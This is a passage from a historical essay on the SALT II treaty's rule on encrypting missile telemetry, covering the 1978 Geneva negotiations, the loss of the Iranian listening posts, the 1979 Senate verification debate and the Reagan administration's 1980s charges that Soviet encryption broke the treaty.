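The United States had practical reasons not to seek a total ban. Most obviously, the Soviets had already rejected even the milder version. Time was also short. In November Brzezinski told Carter in his weekly report that the "window" for an agreement was December and January, and that missing it would mean a delay until at least the autumn of 1979. He also thought the administration could not make further concessions without seriously damaging the treaty's prospects in the Senate.

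A total ban on encryption was also hard to defend under the treaty itself. The rule against deliberate concealment was meant to protect verification, and a state could object that it had no duty to reveal its warhead failures or the quality of its gyroscopes to show that it had kept to a weight limit. The conditional version followed the principle both governments had accepted in 1972, when they prohibited concealment that impeded verification.

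The papers from these months give little support to the idea that the Americans wanted to keep the right to encrypt their own tests. The motive is plausible, because a ban would have applied to both sides and the United States had new missiles to test. In July Vance had asked for freedom to test a new ICBM and the Trident II submarine missile. But officials from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who would have had most reason to raise the point, attended the 1977 meeting that produced the decision to seek a total ban, and the summary records no objection from them. Brzezinski's September memorandum does not mention American tests in connection with encryption either.

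### Geneva, 21 to 23 December

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva just before Christmas, hoping to finish the treaty. On 21 December, as Vance understood him, Gromyko accepted that the two sides could agree on a principle prohibiting any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. That day the Soviets launched another SS-18 with encoded telemetry.

The next morning Vance tried to turn the principle into text. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported that he had repeated the American wording as a statement of what they had agreed. Gromyko preferred a revised Soviet version containing the word "provided". He insisted that this wording placed an obligation on the Soviet Union, and added that the two sides could take compliance disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission.

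The cable does not reproduce the Soviet text, but Gromyko's insistence makes sense if that text first permitted encryption and then attached a condition, as the final treaty does. The American draft prohibited encryption when a condition was met. The difference matters in a dispute because a state that starts with permission to encrypt can continue as before until someone shows that the exception applies. A lawyer might still find the two versions equivalent, since both prohibit only encryption that impedes verification.

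Vance was more worried about an earlier claim by Soviet negotiators that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If they still believed this, their promise would not restrict encryption, because encrypting irrelevant data could never impede verification. Gromyko had neither withdrawn the claim nor acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification. Vance told Washington that he would seek an acknowledgment. Meanwhile, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, the heads of the two delegations, would discuss the wording, and Vance told the Soviets that any change to the American text needed Carter's approval.

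*Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) describes a three-hour meeting with Gromyko on 23 December, held in a soured atmosphere, mostly one-on-one and without interpreters. Vance read Gromyko the paragraph of his instructions on telemetry and stated that encryption as practiced on 29 July would impede verification, even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him. Gromyko also reaffirmed that he accepted the modified wording and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee.

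The talks on other subjects went badly. Gromyko took a new and harder line on pilotless aircraft, and Carter wrote on Vance's message that the Soviets "seem not to want an agreement at this time". The talks ended without a treaty. On encryption, Gromyko had accepted a text and had heard the American interpretation of it, but had not responded to that interpretation.

### The warning of January and the test of April

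Vance's two messages do not mention the flight of 21 December, and he may not yet have known that its telemetry was encrypted. Officials told the New York Times that by the end of January the administration had protested to Moscow that its attempt to impede monitoring of the December test had jeopardised American ability to verify the future treaty. They also admitted that the provision negotiated in December apparently did not specify which information a party needed, so Moscow might go on withholding key data about new missiles. To reduce this ambiguity, the Americans told Moscow that the encryption on 21 December was an example of what the provision would prohibit. The Soviets had not yet replied.

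Early in 1979 the Soviets sent an oral message on the remaining SALT issues, including encryption. Brzezinski passed Carter an assessment by three senior aides, Leslie Gelb of the State Department, Walter Slocombe of the Defense Department and David Aaron of the White House staff. They judged that the Soviet proposal on encryption matched the American position, as long as Moscow did not dispute the "unilateral examples" that the Americans planned to present alongside the text. They recommended that Earle now deliver those examples in Geneva. They also expected trouble in the Senate, which was intensely interested in encryption and might attach a reservation imposing a tougher American interpretation. They advised Carter to discuss the subject at some length with Brezhnev.

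According to the same assessment, the two sides had not yet agreed on the treaty's limits on new missiles. The Soviets had not accepted the American proposal that a change of more than 5 percent should make a missile a new type, and the two sides had not settled how many test flights a new missile could make before it counted as developed. The Americans had authorised their delegation to relax the definition somewhat to match what they could verify. The two governments had thus largely agreed that encryption must not hinder verification before they had settled these limits.

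In April the Soviets encoded telemetry from the SS-18 again. Officials later gave Kaiser different figures for the number of flights that month. By his account, the Soviets accepted the American position later in April that SALT II would prohibit encoding messages related to a new or modified ballistic missile. The April test became public in May through a leak to critics of the treaty. John Lofton, a conservative journalist, asserted at a White House briefing that the Soviets had encoded 29 of 31 radio channels. His figure must refer to a different kind of channel from the thousand or more that Kaiser mentioned, and may cover only part of the broadcast.

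The administration called the leak irresponsible and said that the test had taken place before the two sides agreed on encoding. Officials also said that the United States was concerned about new and modified missiles and did not care whether the Soviets encoded data from an old system like the SS-18 "for the next 10 years". They were confident that eavesdropping devices and satellites could identify a familiar test of an old missile even if the Soviets encoded part of its telemetry.

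That defence is hard to reconcile with the earlier American protests. In December Vance had told Gromyko that the practice of 29 July would impede verification, and in January officials had cited the flight of 21 December as an example of prohibited encoding. Kaiser's sources said that both tests, like the one in April, had involved the SS-18's single warhead. If the United States did not mind encryption on such flights, it had chosen poor examples. The officials could have replied that the practice would impede verification if the Soviets applied it to a new missile, but Vance's short message suggests that he had not put it that way. Soviet diplomats who read the American press in May could reasonably have wondered which statement to believe.

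### What the signed text allows

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, with the rule on telemetry in the Second Common Understanding to paragraph 3 of Article XV. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists allows each party "to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing", including encryption, but bars "deliberate denial of telemetric information", by encryption or other means, if this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

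The text introduces encryption with the words "such as", which makes it one example of denying telemetry. A tester that stopped broadcasting and recorded its measurements on board would also be denying telemetry. In this respect the Americans kept the breadth of their 1977 plan, although the text does not name encapsulation.

The phrase "the provisions of the Treaty" narrows the prohibition again. SALT II does not limit accuracy, so a party may encrypt data that show only accuracy. It may not encrypt data that the other side needs to estimate throw-weight or count re-entry vehicles. The phrase covers every provision, including those on old missiles, such as the cap of ten re-entry vehicles on the SS-18. An encrypted SS-18 test could therefore fall under the rule if it hid a breach of that cap. The officials who spoke to Kaiser described the prohibition more narrowly than the treaty does.

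The verb "impedes" sets no threshold for how much harder verification must become. If a tester left its acceleration channel readable but encoded chamber pressure and fuel flow, an analyst could still see what share of its mass the missile lost at each release, but could estimate throw-weight in kilograms with less certainty. Most readers would say this impedes verification, even though it doesn't make verification impossible. The treaty's First Agreed Statement supports that reading, since it defines concealment as measures taken to "hinder" verification as well as to impede it. A tester could still argue that a small loss of precision does not count.

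The treaty's wording also makes it unclear whether a violation requires intent to hinder verification. In the Second Common Understanding, "deliberate" describes the denial of telemetry, and whether that denial impedes verification is a question of fact. But the First Agreed Statement defines deliberate concealment as measures that a party carries out *deliberately* to hinder or impede verification. A state that encrypts its broadcasts to protect a faulty warhead has denied telemetry on purpose, yet it might say that it never meant to hinder verification. The treaty also gave the Commission the task of considering "unintended impeding" of verification, which it did not have under SALT I, as Robert Buchheim pointed out to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A party could therefore complain without alleging bad faith, but the accused party could also use the category to avoid admitting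 a violation.

The Soviets could not claim that SALT II let them continue encoding telemetry as an established practice. Article XV exempts current practices only in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, and another common understanding states that the ban on concealment extends to testing. The treaty does permit both sides to test penetration aids, which are meant to confuse an enemy's defences and so may also confuse an observer.

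### Who decides, and what silence is worth

The treaty does not say who decides whether a particular denial of telemetry impedes verification. Each government judges for itself what it needs, and the two discuss any disagreement in the Commission. Even then, the testing side would not know what the other could read, and the monitoring side could not explain its objection without exposing its methods. Encrypting the same channel might deprive a country with few sensors of data it needs but barely affect a country with many.

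Even a country testing in good faith would have trouble complying, because it would have to guess which telemetry its rival's intelligence service needed and leave that unencrypted. The rival would not want to help it guess, since a country intending to cheat could use the same help to choose which channels to encrypt.

Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, was more optimistic about the Commission. He told the senators that it had discussed sensitive matters without revealing intelligence sources, and he cited an earlier complaint that the Soviets might have tested the radar of the SA-5, an air defence system, against ballistic missiles. The example is only partly reassuring, because a complaint about a radar reveals that the Americans detected its operation, while one about a telemetry channel may reveal which reading the analysts depend on, as Graybeal himself had warned. He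 also urged Washington to raise questions as soon as it had its facts straight, since delay could encourage the Soviets to test American resolve.

American officials tried to fill this gap in the text with examples, relying on Soviet silence. Gromyko did not object to Vance's statement about the July practice, which was more useful to the Americans than what they had obtained on heavy missiles in 1972, when the Soviet delegation made its disagreement clear. A negotiator who stays silent when the other side explains a phrase, and then accepts the phrase, weakens any later claim to have understood it differently.

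But Gromyko's silence was weak evidence in other ways. He did not say that he agreed. He and Vance were mostly alone, and the State Department's historians found no record of the meeting other than Vance's message. Gromyko still had to take the wording to the Politburo, and the message does not mention any promise to present Vance's interpretation too. A later Soviet government could truthfully say that it had approved a text which did not mention the 29 July test. The aides who advised Carter to discuss the issue with Brezhnev seem to have seen the value of hearing Brezhnev's own answer.

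### Rowny's "Catch 22"

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, said in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the telemetry rule was among the concessions that had turned him against the treaty. He said the Americans had wanted no encryption at all but had given in to a "Catch 22" arrangement in December 1978. By his account, the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the agreement's provisions, then refused to include the provisions the Americans wanted. Rowny called the promise meaningless.

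His reasoning is sound, because a promise not to hide evidence of compliance covers only the evidence needed to check the treaty's limits. Under the definition that the Americans drew up in 1977, for example, a change of guidance would have made a missile a new type, so encoding the guidance channels would have impeded verification. The treaty did not keep that definition, so the Soviets could encode much of the guidance data without breaking the rule.

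Rowny's reasoning is more convincing than his account of events. The United States had proposed a conditional ban by September 1978, so it did not first give up "No encryption, period" in December. The Soviets also did not keep every relevant provision out. The signed treaty limited throw-weight, launch-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles, and it included the 5 percent tolerance that the Soviets were still resisting at the start of 1979. Rowny was describing the position in December, when these limits were unfinished and the promise might have covered very little. He does not seem to have revised his judgment once the limits were settled.

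Officials defending the agreement relied on those limits. "The Russians accept our positions on new and modified missiles," one told Kaiser, adding, "That's what matters." A Senate aide who opposed the treaty answered that the United States might not be able to tell that a test involved an old missile if the Soviets had encoded some of the revealing data. The Americans would have to identify the missile before they knew whether they could tolerate encryption on its flight, and the encryption might prevent them from identifying it. This second circular problem remained after the treaty was completed.

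How serious this was depended on sensors that neither the official nor the aide could discuss with a reporter. Satellites and radar could often distinguish an SS-18 from an unfamiliar missile because the SS-18 was by far the largest in the Soviet force. They would have had more trouble with a modified missile that looked like its predecessor and differed mainly in weight, the kind of change the 5 percent rule was meant to cover.

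## The lost listening posts in Iran and the Senate debate of 1979

Unencrypted telemetry helps the other side only if it has an antenna placed where it can receive the signal. In early 1979, as the two governments were settling the last terms of SALT II, the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of the two stations best placed to receive signals from missiles ascending from Tyuratam. Senators then had to judge a treaty whose limits on missile size had relied partly on those stations for verification.

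### What the Iranian stations heard

The CIA ran both stations, code-named TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II. One stood in the grounds of the Shah's hunting palace at Behshahr, near the Caspian Sea. The agency set up the other in 1964 on a mountain near Kabkan, in north-eastern Iran, much closer to Tyuratam than the American sites in Turkey, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases in Iran* (2024) reprints a 1979 newspaper interview with Philip McCabe, who said he had worked at both as a CIA analyst. By his account, 15 to 18 Americans ran the Kabkan station, at 6,500 feet (about 2,000 metres) and 650 miles (about 1,050 kilometres) from Tyuratam. Soviet aircraft sometimes flew low over it to photograph the antennas, because their size and shape showed which frequencies the Americans were monitoring.

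The curve of the earth hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough. From a 2,000-metre mountain 1,050 kilometres away, a missile comes into view at an altitude of about 60 kilometres, or somewhat less because the atmosphere bends radio waves. A large missile is then probably near the end of its first-stage burn. Trabzon, an American site on Turkey's Black Sea coast, is about 2,000 kilometres from Tyuratam. From there the same missile stays below the horizon until it is more than 200 kilometres up and has burnt most of its propellant. The Iranian stations could therefore record the missile while it was much heavier and closer to its launch-weight.

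Time's *Spies in the Sky* reports that the Iranian posts, together with satellites, revealed the length, diameter and launch-weight of Soviet missiles. Those are three of the four measurements to which SALT II applied its 5 percent tolerance. Both stations had already closed by April 1979, when, according to the New York Times report by Burt (1979), *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, Moscow accepted that tolerance.

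Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the stations' round-the-clock watch on the test ranges was more critical. He said it had allowed them to alert satellites and send aircraft up from Alaska in time to see the end of a flight.

The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* recounts that the United States had already lost other sites. It closed its station at Peshawar, in Pakistan, by 1970 after the lease ran out, and the Iranian stations took over part of that work. Civil war drove the Americans from a station in Ethiopia in the mid-1970s. Operations in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975, after Washington imposed an arms embargo there. Each station depended on the goodwill of a government with its own reasons to quarrel with the United States.

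CIA technicians abandoned Behshahr on 31 January 1979. The Kabkan crew got out in late February, after revolutionaries had held them captive. A Washington Post reporter who visited Behshahr in May found about 50 Iranian airmen guarding the site and the air conditioning still cooling the radar dome. "Everything works, even the lights," the lieutenant in charge told him. But the station had no trained operators, and it could not produce intelligence without them.

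### U-2s, Turkey and satellites

The administration's main stopgap was the U-2, a reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 20 kilometres. From that height it could pick up a missile 1,050 kilometres away once the missile had climbed a little over 20 kilometres, which is better than the view from Kabkan. In 1959 a U-2 on the Soviet-Iranian border had already recorded telemetry from the first stage of a Soviet ICBM, which EB-47 aircraft had failed to do.

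A U-2 could collect telemetry only if it was in the air during the missile test. An official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an Aviation Week article of 16 April 1979, said that the Americans would need to know of a test well in advance, and that the U-2's antennas were far less sensitive than those on the ground. Graham called the idea of relying on the aircraft a fraud, since it could neither stay up all day nor carry the tons of equipment the Americans had kept in Iran. The planned bases were also in doubt because they were in Pakistan, and Washington had just cut off aid to that country over its attempt to build a uranium enrichment plant.

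Graham thought stations in Turkey would be virtually useless because the Caucasus Mountains stood in the way. His claim was too strong in general, since operators in Turkey had been recording Soviet missiles since 1956. It was closer to the truth for the early part of a flight from Tyuratam, which would have been too far away for them to observe even without the mountains.

Satellites would not depend on a host country, but Graham doubted that any could supply the missing evidence before the treaty period ended in 1985. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, two Ohio State University academics, were more hopeful in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing. They wrote that four Rhyolite satellites were already intercepting Soviet telemetry, though the government had not confirmed this. Humphrey wrote that Soviet spies had compromised Rhyolite, perhaps before 1974,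 and that this may have helped persuade the Soviets to start encrypting their telemetry.

### One year or five

Admiral Turner, the CIA director, said publicly in mid-April that the loss had impaired American ability to detect cheating, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. In leaked closed-session testimony, he reportedly told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the United States could not fully make up for the loss until 1984. Senator Jake Garn, a Republican opponent of the treaty, concluded that verification had become impossible.

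Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the official answer on 17 April in a statement printed with The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that in about a year the United States would regain enough capability to verify SALT II "adequately". On television the next day, he said the government would be able to verify the agreement from the moment it was signed.

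Turner's leaked figure and Brown's official one therefore hardly differed. The dispute was over how much of the lost information was needed to verify the treaty. A CIA spokesman told Burt that much of what the Iranian posts had collected was irrelevant to verification, so the United States did not need to replace all of it at once. His point about surplus information is fair, but it fits poorly with Turner's demand the year before for a total ban on encryption.

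The White House was nevertheless angry with Turner. Jody Powell, Carter's press secretary, accused senators of leaking a distorted version of his testimony. Other aides resented his refusal to say whether the treaty was verifiable, which he called a "political question". His position was defensible, because an intelligence agency can estimate the chance of detecting a change in a missile, but elected officials have to decide what chance is good enough. Some officials also blamed him for the monitoring gap, because he had reportedly vetoed earlier proposals to replace the stations with satellites.

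Brown was confident partly because a Soviet test programme took so long. The main risk to the treaty came from new or modified ICBMs, each of which would need about 20 flights over several years. He argued that the Americans might miss some flights and some data from others, but they would judge compliance from the whole series.

Monitoring repeated tests makes up for accidental gaps in the recordings. If a station had an even chance of recording each flight, it would almost certainly get several good recordings out of 20. But more recordings would not fill gaps that recur on every flight, such as when an antenna has no line of sight to the first stage or a channel is always encrypted. Nor would they correct a wrong assumption about thrust.

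### The code and the tape capsule

The Aviation Week article of 16 April, which relied mostly on unnamed officials, reported that the Soviets sent about 50 channels of telemetry during an ICBM test, far fewer than the thousand or more that Kaiser's sources counted. One official said that the Soviets had been encrypting with a one-time code, in which the sender uses a key for a single message and then discards it. Collecting more signals from a new station would not help to break such a code if the sender used it properly.

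He mainly feared that the Soviets would encrypt fuel-flow data and claim that the treaty allowed it. Without that data, he said, a missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight would be hard to determine. Other channels could partly make up for the loss, but only if the Soviets left them readable. He worried less about accuracy, because the United States had a secret way of determining it without telemetry. If that was true, encryption alone could not have hidden the missiles' accuracy, and the United States would have lost little by letting the Soviets encrypt accuracy data.

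The article's most alarming claim concerned a device that the officials called a "tape bucket". They said the missile would record its measurements on tape and drop a capsule after a stage separated. The capsule would parachute down and steer itself to a radio beacon, and the re-entry vehicles would carry to Kamchatka a recording of the last part of the flight. The officials thought the Soviets might already have tested the system on an ICBM. Brown's statement the next day did not mention it, and the claim remained unconfirmed.

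Such a system would have suited the Soviet Union, whose test missiles flew largely over its own territory, where crews could collect the capsules. But range staff would still need some live readings, and a capsule may not survive an explosion, so engineers could lose the recording of a failure when they most needed it. The officials said that the draft treaty did not specifically prohibit the device. The signed text covered the denial of telemetry by means other than encryption, and START I later explicitly restricted on-board recording.

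### What counted as adequate

The administration argued that the treaty was "adequately" verifiable, meaning that the United States would discover any cheating serious enough to endanger the country before the Soviets could complete it. It did not claim that it could detect every violation. Milburn and Watman defended this standard by arguing that verification has no value apart from the benefits of the treaty. On their view, monitoring is good enough if it makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation.

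Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had withheld his support at the signing because of the loss in Iran. In July he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that intelligence briefings had since satisfied him (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). He said that no violation that could affect the strategic balance could go undetected. Turner made a more guarded claim in a letter of 1 August, which the committee published. He wrote that the intelligence agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to give confidence that the Soviets could not gain a substantial strategic advantage by cheating. For the few provisions they could monitor less well, he expected the risk of being caught to make cheating unattractive, a judgment about Soviet motives that critics of the treaty had no reason to share.

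Milburn and Watman also calculated the chance that the Americans would miss a new weapon the Soviets built in secret. If the Americans had only an even chance of noticing it at each of four stages (development, testing, production and deployment), the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, although a government that hides one stage well will probably hide the others well too. It also leaves out the case that troubled the critics most, a missile that grows by 8 percent instead of the permitted 5. The Soviets would not need a secret factory or test range for this. They could fly the missile in full view, and the Americans would have to detect the extra 3 percent from their measurements. Humphrey's objection that the United States knew the volume of existing Soviet missiles only to within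 about 10 percent applied to this kind of cheating. Graham accused officials of changing the meaning of verification in the manner of Orwell's "newspeak".

The administration could answer that a few percent of extra weight mattered little unless the cheater used it for warheads. With the earlier hypothetical payload of 5,200 kilograms, a 10 percent error could hide two more re-entry vehicles of 192 kilograms each. But the Soviets would have to test the extra vehicles, and American shipboard radars near the impact area, unaffected by the revolution, could detect them. Heavier warheads would be harder to detect than additional ones, although Milburn and Watman believed that the shipboard sensors could also estimate weight.

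The administration had the better argument about military danger, since the United States could live with small violations of the 5 percent rule. Its critics were more persuasive about the rule itself, because the negotiators had written a tolerance finer than American analysts could reliably measure, so the United States could not have proved such violations.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached a similar conclusion in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty*, published in October 1979. The committee reported high or high-to-moderate confidence in monitoring most of the limits on numbers. It called monitoring the limits on weapons' characteristics "a far more difficult task" and had only low confidence in monitoring some provisions. In a footnote, the committee warned that these ratings measured uncertainty, not the military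 importance of what the United States might miss.

The committee expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity in the text and continue nearly all their existing concealment, but it found that the treaty improved American monitoring overall because without it the Soviets could conceal as much as they liked. This was a strong reply to senators who treated the lost stations as grounds for rejection. Rejecting SALT II would not have reopened Kabkan, and it would have removed the only specific restriction on encrypting the telemetry that the remaining stations could intercept.

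Ratification also faced obstacles other than verification. General Alexander Haig, who had just retired as NATO's commander in Europe, urged the Senate to postpone the treaty until the government had committed to stronger forces and the Senate had resolved the treaty's flaws. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, also wanted conditions on defence met first. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked for a delay, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

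Humphrey thought it irresponsible of Carter to observe the treaty anyway because, in his view, the United States could do little to monitor or enforce Soviet compliance. He also claimed that Moscow had twice publicly denied any legal duty to respect the treaty before ratification.

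## Soviet encryption in the 1980s and the American charge of cheating

The main dispute over SALT II's telemetry rule came after the Senate had shelved the treaty. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began testing several new missiles of a kind whose weight SALT II limited, and reportedly encrypted far more telemetry than it had in the 1970s. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that this encryption broke Soviet commitments under the treaty. Soviet officials denied it and asked which measurements the Americans needed, but the Americans refused to tell them.

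### Which missiles, and how much of the signal

The Soviets had encoded some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), and reportedly increased the practice sharply around 1981. *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists' review of the American case, also dates the increase to 1981 and names three missiles: the SS-24, a new multiple-warhead ICBM; the SS-25, a truck-mounted single-warhead ICBM; and the SS-N-20, a multiple-warhead submarine missile. The SS-24 first flew in 1982 and the SS-25 in early 1983, so the increase must have begun on other missiles. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record also includes a version of the SS-18.

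The administration dated the problem earlier. *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a secret directive that Reagan issued on 14 January 1984, refers to a "high degree of encryption" since 1979. Both dates could be right if the Soviets encrypted a good deal from 1979 and much more from 1981, but the difference affects the legal part of the charge.

The government classified the extent of the encryption, and the figures that became public varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists cited reports ranging from 30 to 98 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) claimed that the Soviets had encoded more than 90 percent of the data from SS-25 tests, and the list in the Congressional Record put the share at 95 to 100 percent. According to the Post, a missile usually sent 40 to 60 channels. An eavesdropper could still have read 28 to 42 of them at 30 percent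 encryption, four to six at 90 percent, and about one at 98 percent.

John Lofton claimed that the Soviets encrypted 29 of 31 telemetry channels, or 94 percent, in the SS-18 test of April 1979, a disputed figure. If it is roughly right, they had already encrypted individual flights almost completely before they signed SALT II. In that case, the change after 1981 was that they did so routinely and on new missiles.

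The public percentages don't show whether the Soviets broke the rule, because they don't show which channels were encoded. Encoding 90 percent of the channels might in principle have been permissible if acceleration and thrust stayed readable, but the higher the percentage, the less likely it is that the necessary channels stayed open.

American officials also worried about other ways of withholding data. The Federation of American Scientists reported concern that the Soviets were using recoverable capsules, or beaming signals too narrowly for foreign stations to pick up. The Heritage Foundation, citing defence and intelligence officials, wrote that the Soviets had jammed American satellites during missile tests since late 1983. Jamming would have broken a different rule, the ABM Treaty's legally binding ban on interfering with national technical means. None of the nineteen judgments that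 Reagan approved in February 1985 concerned jamming, but he ordered an urgent study of a twentieth issue, the denial of data needed for monitoring.

### The findings sent to Congress

In 1982 Reagan set up a senior group to examine Soviet compliance, and Congress then asked him for a report. On 23 January 1984 the White House (1984) released his message with a fact sheet on seven issues, including toxin weapons and nuclear tests. The administration found that "Soviet encryption practices constitute a violation of a legal obligation prior to 1981" and of a political commitment after that year. It also described the encryption of telemetry on new missiles as an example of "deliberate impeding of verification".

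The administration qualified most of its other findings on missiles and nuclear tests. The table compares how certain it was about encryption and three other issues in successive findings. Krasnoyarsk was the site of a large radar that the Americans believed the ABM Treaty prohibited, and another unratified treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
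|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry encryption | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a banned second new type | Probable violation | Violation | Violation, by deployment as well as testing |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation |

Encryption was the only one of these four issues on which the administration claimed certainty from the start. This was partly because listeners can observe encryption directly when they receive a signal they cannot read, whereas they need many flights to judge a missile's weight. The finding combined the claim that the Soviets had encrypted their telemetry, which nobody could seriously doubt, with the claim that the missing data impeded verification, which depended on the administration's own view of what its analysts needed. The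 White House stated both with the same confidence and published no figures for either.

In his message to Congress on 1 February 1985, released by the White House (1985), Reagan reaffirmed the finding and complained that the Soviets had neither satisfactorily explained their conduct nor corrected it. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive of 6 February, gives the exact wording. It states that the encryption had continued "despite U.S. requests for corrective action" and dates the violation of the political commitment from 1982, whereas the earlier text had put it after 1981.

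A further White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), dated 20 December, discusses encryption only in connection with the SS-25 and repeats the judgment of January 1984. It adds the charge that the Soviets were hiding which launcher belonged to which missile in SS-25 tests. Reagan warned that Soviet concealment could also make it harder to assess "the critical parameters of any future missile", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987), the last report to deal with the matter, lists "extensive encryption of telemetry" as one of four Soviet violations of SALT II.

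In October 1984 Reagan gave Congress a fifth, harsher document, a report by his General Advisory Committee on arms control, an independent panel. He had kept it for ten months, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, and forwarded it without formally endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington lobbying group, dismissed it as "largely stale claims".

### What an unratified treaty required

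States that have signed a treaty but not ratified it do not yet have to carry out its terms, but under international law they must not "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty while ratification is pending. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies this rule. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a party to the convention in the early 1980s, so the American claim relied on customary law. The White House held that the duty lasted until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II.

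This duty is narrower than the treaty itself. A signatory can depart from one clause without defeating the treaty's purpose, so to prove a violation before 1981 the Americans had to show more than that an encrypted test had impeded verification. They could argue that a treaty limiting missile weight serves no purpose if nobody can check the weight. The Soviets could reply that a few encrypted flights did no lasting harm, because open broadcasts could resume once the treaty took effect.

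The evidence for those years is also the thinnest. The Post and the Federation of American Scientists both placed the large increase around 1981, when the legal obligation was ending, according to the White House. Only the secret directive referred to heavy encryption since 1979. The wording also did not cover 1981, since the legal obligation ended before that year and the violation of the political commitment began after it.

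From 1982 the charge rested on political commitments, and breaking such commitments is not unlawful. Reagan decided that year not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint, and the Soviets had said that they would abide by its provisions too. The difference between a legal and a political duty mattered less in practice than it might seem, because no court was going to hear a complaint about either. In both cases, the strongest sanction available to the Americans was to stop observing the treaty's limits themselves.

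### The exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration hesitated for months before complaining, reportedly because it feared legitimizing a treaty it disliked. It raised encryption in the Commission and through diplomats in 1983. In a Washington Times article, *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, Gertz (1985) described the talks, drawing on a secret 1984 report on Soviet violations. The Americans asked why the Soviets had concealed data on an SS-25 test. The Soviet commissioner denied the charge but added that the two sides had "no strict obligations to act in accordance" with a treaty that had never been ratified.

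He was right that the treaty was not legally binding when the SS-25 first flew in 1983. By the White House's own analysis, the legal duty to observe it had ended in 1981. But his remark did not answer the complaint, because Moscow had promised to observe the treaty anyway. It also weakened his denial, since a government confident that it was complying would have little reason to mention that the treaty was not binding.

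According to the secret report, he then asked which measurements the Americans could not pick up. Officials who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists said instead that the Soviets offered to discuss the subject if Washington would indicate which channels it needed for verification. The Americans replied that the Soviets already knew which channels these were and that there was nothing further to discuss.

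Two years later the positions had hardly changed. In the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), American agencies prepared for the Commission's October 1985 session. A covering memo called the government "highly fractured" over the session, but the agencies agreed on how to handle encryption. They noted that the Soviets still wanted the United States to designate the channels it needed, and that Washington had been "unwilling to provide those parameters".

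The Americans had made two requests of their own. They asked the Soviets to stop encrypting telemetry altogether, which went beyond SALT II, since the treaty expressly permits some encryption. They also asked the Soviets to return to their practices of June 1979, when the treaty was signed. The Americans had carefully evaluated those practices and were in effect accepting them as good enough for monitoring.

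The request to return to 1979 practice was more skilful, because the Soviets knew what they had encoded then and could go back to it without either side having to name a telemetry channel. The Americans had used a similar baseline before. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported their position that neither side could conceal more than it had when the two countries signed SALT I. But the SS-24 and SS-25 were solid-fuel missiles that had not flown in 1979. Solid-fuel missiles have no propellant pumps or liquid levels to measure, so Soviet practice on older liquid-fuel missiles could not fully determine what data the new ones should transmit unencrypted.

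The delegation also had instructions to accuse the Soviets of changing "the rules in the middle of the game". The same passage calls the Soviets' ability to interpret the treaty this way "a major shortcoming of the Treaty". This came close to admitting that the text allowed the Soviet reading, even if that reading violated the spirit in which the Americans had signed.

William Casey, the CIA director, wanted the delegation to tell the Soviets clearly that encryption had to stop if the two countries were to preserve existing agreements and reach new ones. He also wanted the subject handled "low-key", as in the previous session, and the paper describes these two aims as compatible. Censors removed some of the surrounding text before the paper's release, including a qualification the delegation was to add to its request.

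### Why the Americans would not name the channels

According to Gertz's account of the secret report, the Americans refused because an answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American electronic collectors. If, for example, the Americans had asked for chamber pressure from a missile's second and third stages but not its first, Soviet engineers could have inferred that American stations still could not pick up first-stage signals after the loss of the posts in Iran. If they had asked for fuel flow for one missile but not another, the engineers could have inferred that the Americans had a different way of estimating thrust for the other missile. An accurate list would also have confirmed that American analysts had matched each line on their strips to the right instrument.

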